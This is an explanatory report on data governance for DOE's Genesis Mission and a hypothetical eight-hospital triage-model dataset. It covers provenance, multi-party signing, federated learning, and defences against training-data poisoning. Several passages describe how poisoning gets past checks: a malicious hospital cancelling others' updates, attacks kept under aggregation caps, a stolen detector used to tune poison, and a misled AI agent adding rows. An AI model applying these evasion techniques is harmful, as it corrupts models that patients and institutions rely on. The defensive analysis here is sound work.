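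BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* criticises the order for lacking public protocols on data access and supplier vetting. DOE has since published more detail, mostly as goals. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, promises fine-grained access control, audit trails, and data that carries a record of its own history.

In May, the data team's co-lead presented more specific plans in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026). Each laboratory or other owner keeps its data, decides who may use it, and accepts a "data contract" that sets out the platform's requirements. Documentation comes in three tiers. Every dataset has a catalogue entry, which software can often fill in. A data card explains the dataset's background and methods. A datasheet, which a person should write, gives the fullest account of how the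 data was created. Datasheets are meant for "published, elite datasets", so many other datasets may have much thinner records.

Grisham also proposes storing "every 'thought' and response" that the platform's AI generates, partly to improve later models. Such data can carry hidden traits from one model to another, so the platform should label each item with the model that generated it and that model's base model.

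### What DOE has built in a year

DOE announced over $320 million in its first awards in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Some of the money went to the American Science Cloud, which links the laboratories' data and computers. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*, the cloud "federates rather than centralizes", so work can run where the data already is, under a shared login system and policies.

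American Science Cloud's *Data Catalog* describes a working search service that is open only to early users. Data owners manage their own entries. The platform will control access using sensitivity labels for each dataset, which were due on 1 October 2026.

The catalogue stores many references to data held elsewhere, so it has the same weakness as LAION-5B's lists of links unless its entries include hashes. Its public description includes a promise of a minimum set of required fields but no mention of hashes, so users should ask for hashes.

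DOE's published material also makes it hard to judge how it vets partners. A rotating council of six people from the laboratories assesses new partnerships "from a technical perspective", according to DOE's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026). A separate consortium handles contracts. The fact sheet does not mention checks on who owns a company or who can alter its data, although DOE may make these checks elsewhere.

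Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has said that its teams use AI to attack their own systems and then improve the defences, but he gave no results (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The mission chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to Gil's figures in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In November, he acknowledged that making existing datasets ready for AI still needs "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

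The European Union has already set detailed rules for a comparable system in its European Health Data Space regulation. Researchers will have to analyse patient data inside a secure environment. Only a limited number of identifiable people may add, change or delete data there, the operator must log activity, and users may take out only non-personal results. The rules for research take effect in March 2029. Their main purpose is privacy, but limiting who can change the data also protects its integrity.

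### Eight hospitals and one dataset

Suppose the hospital and seven others want to train a better triage model on their combined 240,000 messages and replies, 30,000 from each. A cloud company will provide the computers.

They first have to decide where to keep the data. The usual objection to a central store is that it gives attackers a single target. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of breaking into any one store in a year. If each hospital keeps its own data, the chance that at least one of the eight has a break-in is:

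1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

The expected loss is 2% of the messages a year whether they are kept in a central store or separately at each hospital. But a single break-in at the central store gives a thief all the messages, while separate stores limit the loss to an eighth of them.

Leaving the data with its owners, however, raises the yearly chance of a poisoning opportunity from 2% to 15%. The hospital's planning threshold was 50 bad replies, and every member holds 30,000 replies, so an intruder can plant enough bad ones through whichever hospital has the weakest security. The calculation assumes equal and independent defences, though a central store would probably have better security staff but attract more attackers.

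The hospitals could keep their own records and send only the rows needed for training. A small joint team would screen those rows and freeze them as a numbered version. Training would use only that version, so a later break-in at one hospital could not alter the training data.

**Adding data.** Approving a hospital as a member does little to vet the people who add data for it, as the case of W07 showed. Every row therefore needs one code for the hospital and another for the person who added it. New rows should wait in a separate area until someone from another hospital has reviewed a sample. AI agents need their own accounts, with permission to read data but not add it, because one misled agent could add thousands of rows in minutes. Grisham lists the difference between human and agent access among the problems Genesis still has to solve.

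**Holding the signing keys.** Each hospital signs its own rows, and at least five of the eight must sign each version of the dataset before anyone trains on it. An intruder who steals one key could forge that hospital's rows but could not approve a version. The cloud company should hold none of these keys, because it already controls the machines that store the data. Requiring five signatures could delay an urgent correction if four signers are absent.

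All eight hospitals should be able to see every version's hash and who approved it in the log, though staff names can stay with their employer unless an auditor needs them. A log of who used which datasets may reveal what a team is working on, so a platform with classified research would need separate logs for different levels of secrecy.

The log also needs protection from whoever keeps it. *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording provenance across institutions on a blockchain, a shared log that many participants hold copies of. Eight hospitals that know each other can get most of the same protection by sending one another the weekly log root that the first hospital already emails to its auditor.

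When a hospital leaves a shared data platform, the other members can cancel its accounts, stop accepting its key and delete its rows from future versions of the dataset. Deleting the rows won't remove their effect on models already trained on them, so the contract should specify whether those models may stay in use, perhaps until the next planned retraining. It should also require the hospital to keep its original records for a few years, in case someone traces poisoned data to it after it has left.

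The cloud company may also leave, or double its prices. The hospitals should be able to export the data, the log and the provenance records in a format that other software can read, and they should test the export once a year.

### Federated learning

If privacy law prevents the hospitals from pooling patients' messages, they can use federated learning, which trains one model across separate datasets. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own data and returns the changed parameters. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result for another round:

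θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) θ_k

Here θ_k is the model that hospital k returns, n_k is its number of records, and n is the total. The messages never leave the hospitals, which limits what a thief could get from the coordinator. Some risk remains, because researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the returned parameters.

The same separation makes poisoned data harder to find, because the coordinator receives only eight sets of numbers in each round. It cannot search for near-copies, count unusual words or ask a nurse to read suspicious replies.

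One dishonest member can also have a large effect. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, seven hospitals return 1.10, and the eighth returns 0.30. With equal weights, the average is:

(7 × 1.10 + 0.30) / 8 = 1.00

The eighth hospital's update has cancelled out the other seven. If the coordinator lets no hospital move the parameter by more than 0.15, it counts the eighth hospital's 0.30 as 0.85, and the average becomes 1.07. Taking the median instead would give 1.10. But an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds can stay under the cap, and an honest children's hospital may return unusual values because its patients are different. A strict rule would discard much of what the model could learn from that hospital.

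Secure aggregation, which protects privacy, can make this worse. Pairs of hospitals agree on secret random numbers, then one hospital adds them to its parameters and the other subtracts them from its own. The numbers cancel in the total, so the coordinator learns the sum but cannot see what any hospital contributed, including which one returned 0.30. Hospitals can prove cryptographically that their changes are within a cap, but this takes extra computing.

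The hospitals can do some of the inspection themselves. All eight could run the same screening software, sign a hash of their own dataset before each round, and keep the rows so that an auditor can visit and check them. The signed dataset also gives its number of rows, which stops a hospital from claiming extra records to gain more weight in the training. If the model later gives a bad answer, the coordinator can repeat the training eight times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and see when the answer improves. This takes far less computation than the 30,000 runs needed to test individual rows, but it identifies only the hospital.

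### Dependence, influence and spying

Public bodies may lose skills and control when companies supply most of a platform. Wilkinson reports that industry has committed $2.5 billion to the Genesis mission in computing, model access and other help. A Senate committee's draft budget would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work at DOE next year, though the two figures cover different periods. Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion, so companies are not paying for most of the mission. Free computing can still create dependence if switching suppliers later would be slow and expensive.

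DOE has kept some control by building its own layer of software over the laboratories' computers. The American Science Cloud still invites cloud companies to help design and test its services, and plans for secure data access in their environments, so Lockwood overstates its independence in writing that it has "virtually nothing to do with" commercial cloud providers. Public bodies need enough of their own engineers to check a vendor's work and run the yearly export. They should also make sure they own the cleaned data and its provenance records. MeriTalk reports that Genesis teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, but an agreement on inventions may not cover a cleaned dataset.

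Companies may also shape the rules they will have to follow. The Genesis consortium has about 70 members and plans working groups on model validation and data standards. According to FedScoop, these groups will also address data governance and compliance. A company has an interest in standards that its product already meets. But officials who write rules without engineers may demand something impossible, such as proof that web data contains no poison. It makes sense to let companies draft technical options, publish the drafts, and leave the decision to officials with no stake in them. TrojAI's separation of testers from developers is a good model for checking compliance.

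Hostile states have good reason to spy on partners that study attacks and defences. A stolen detector would let an attacker adjust poisoned data until the detector missed it, and a doctoral student's laptop may be easier to break into than an intelligence agency. Vetting reduces this risk, but it also excludes some capable researchers and cannot prevent a trusted person from losing a password. The partners can instead limit what each person holds. TrojAI's testers kept the final test models to themselves, and a hospital could give researchers invented patient messages instead of real ones. Researchers who need real poisoned data can work on it in an isolated system, where a mistake cannot put it into a dataset other people use.
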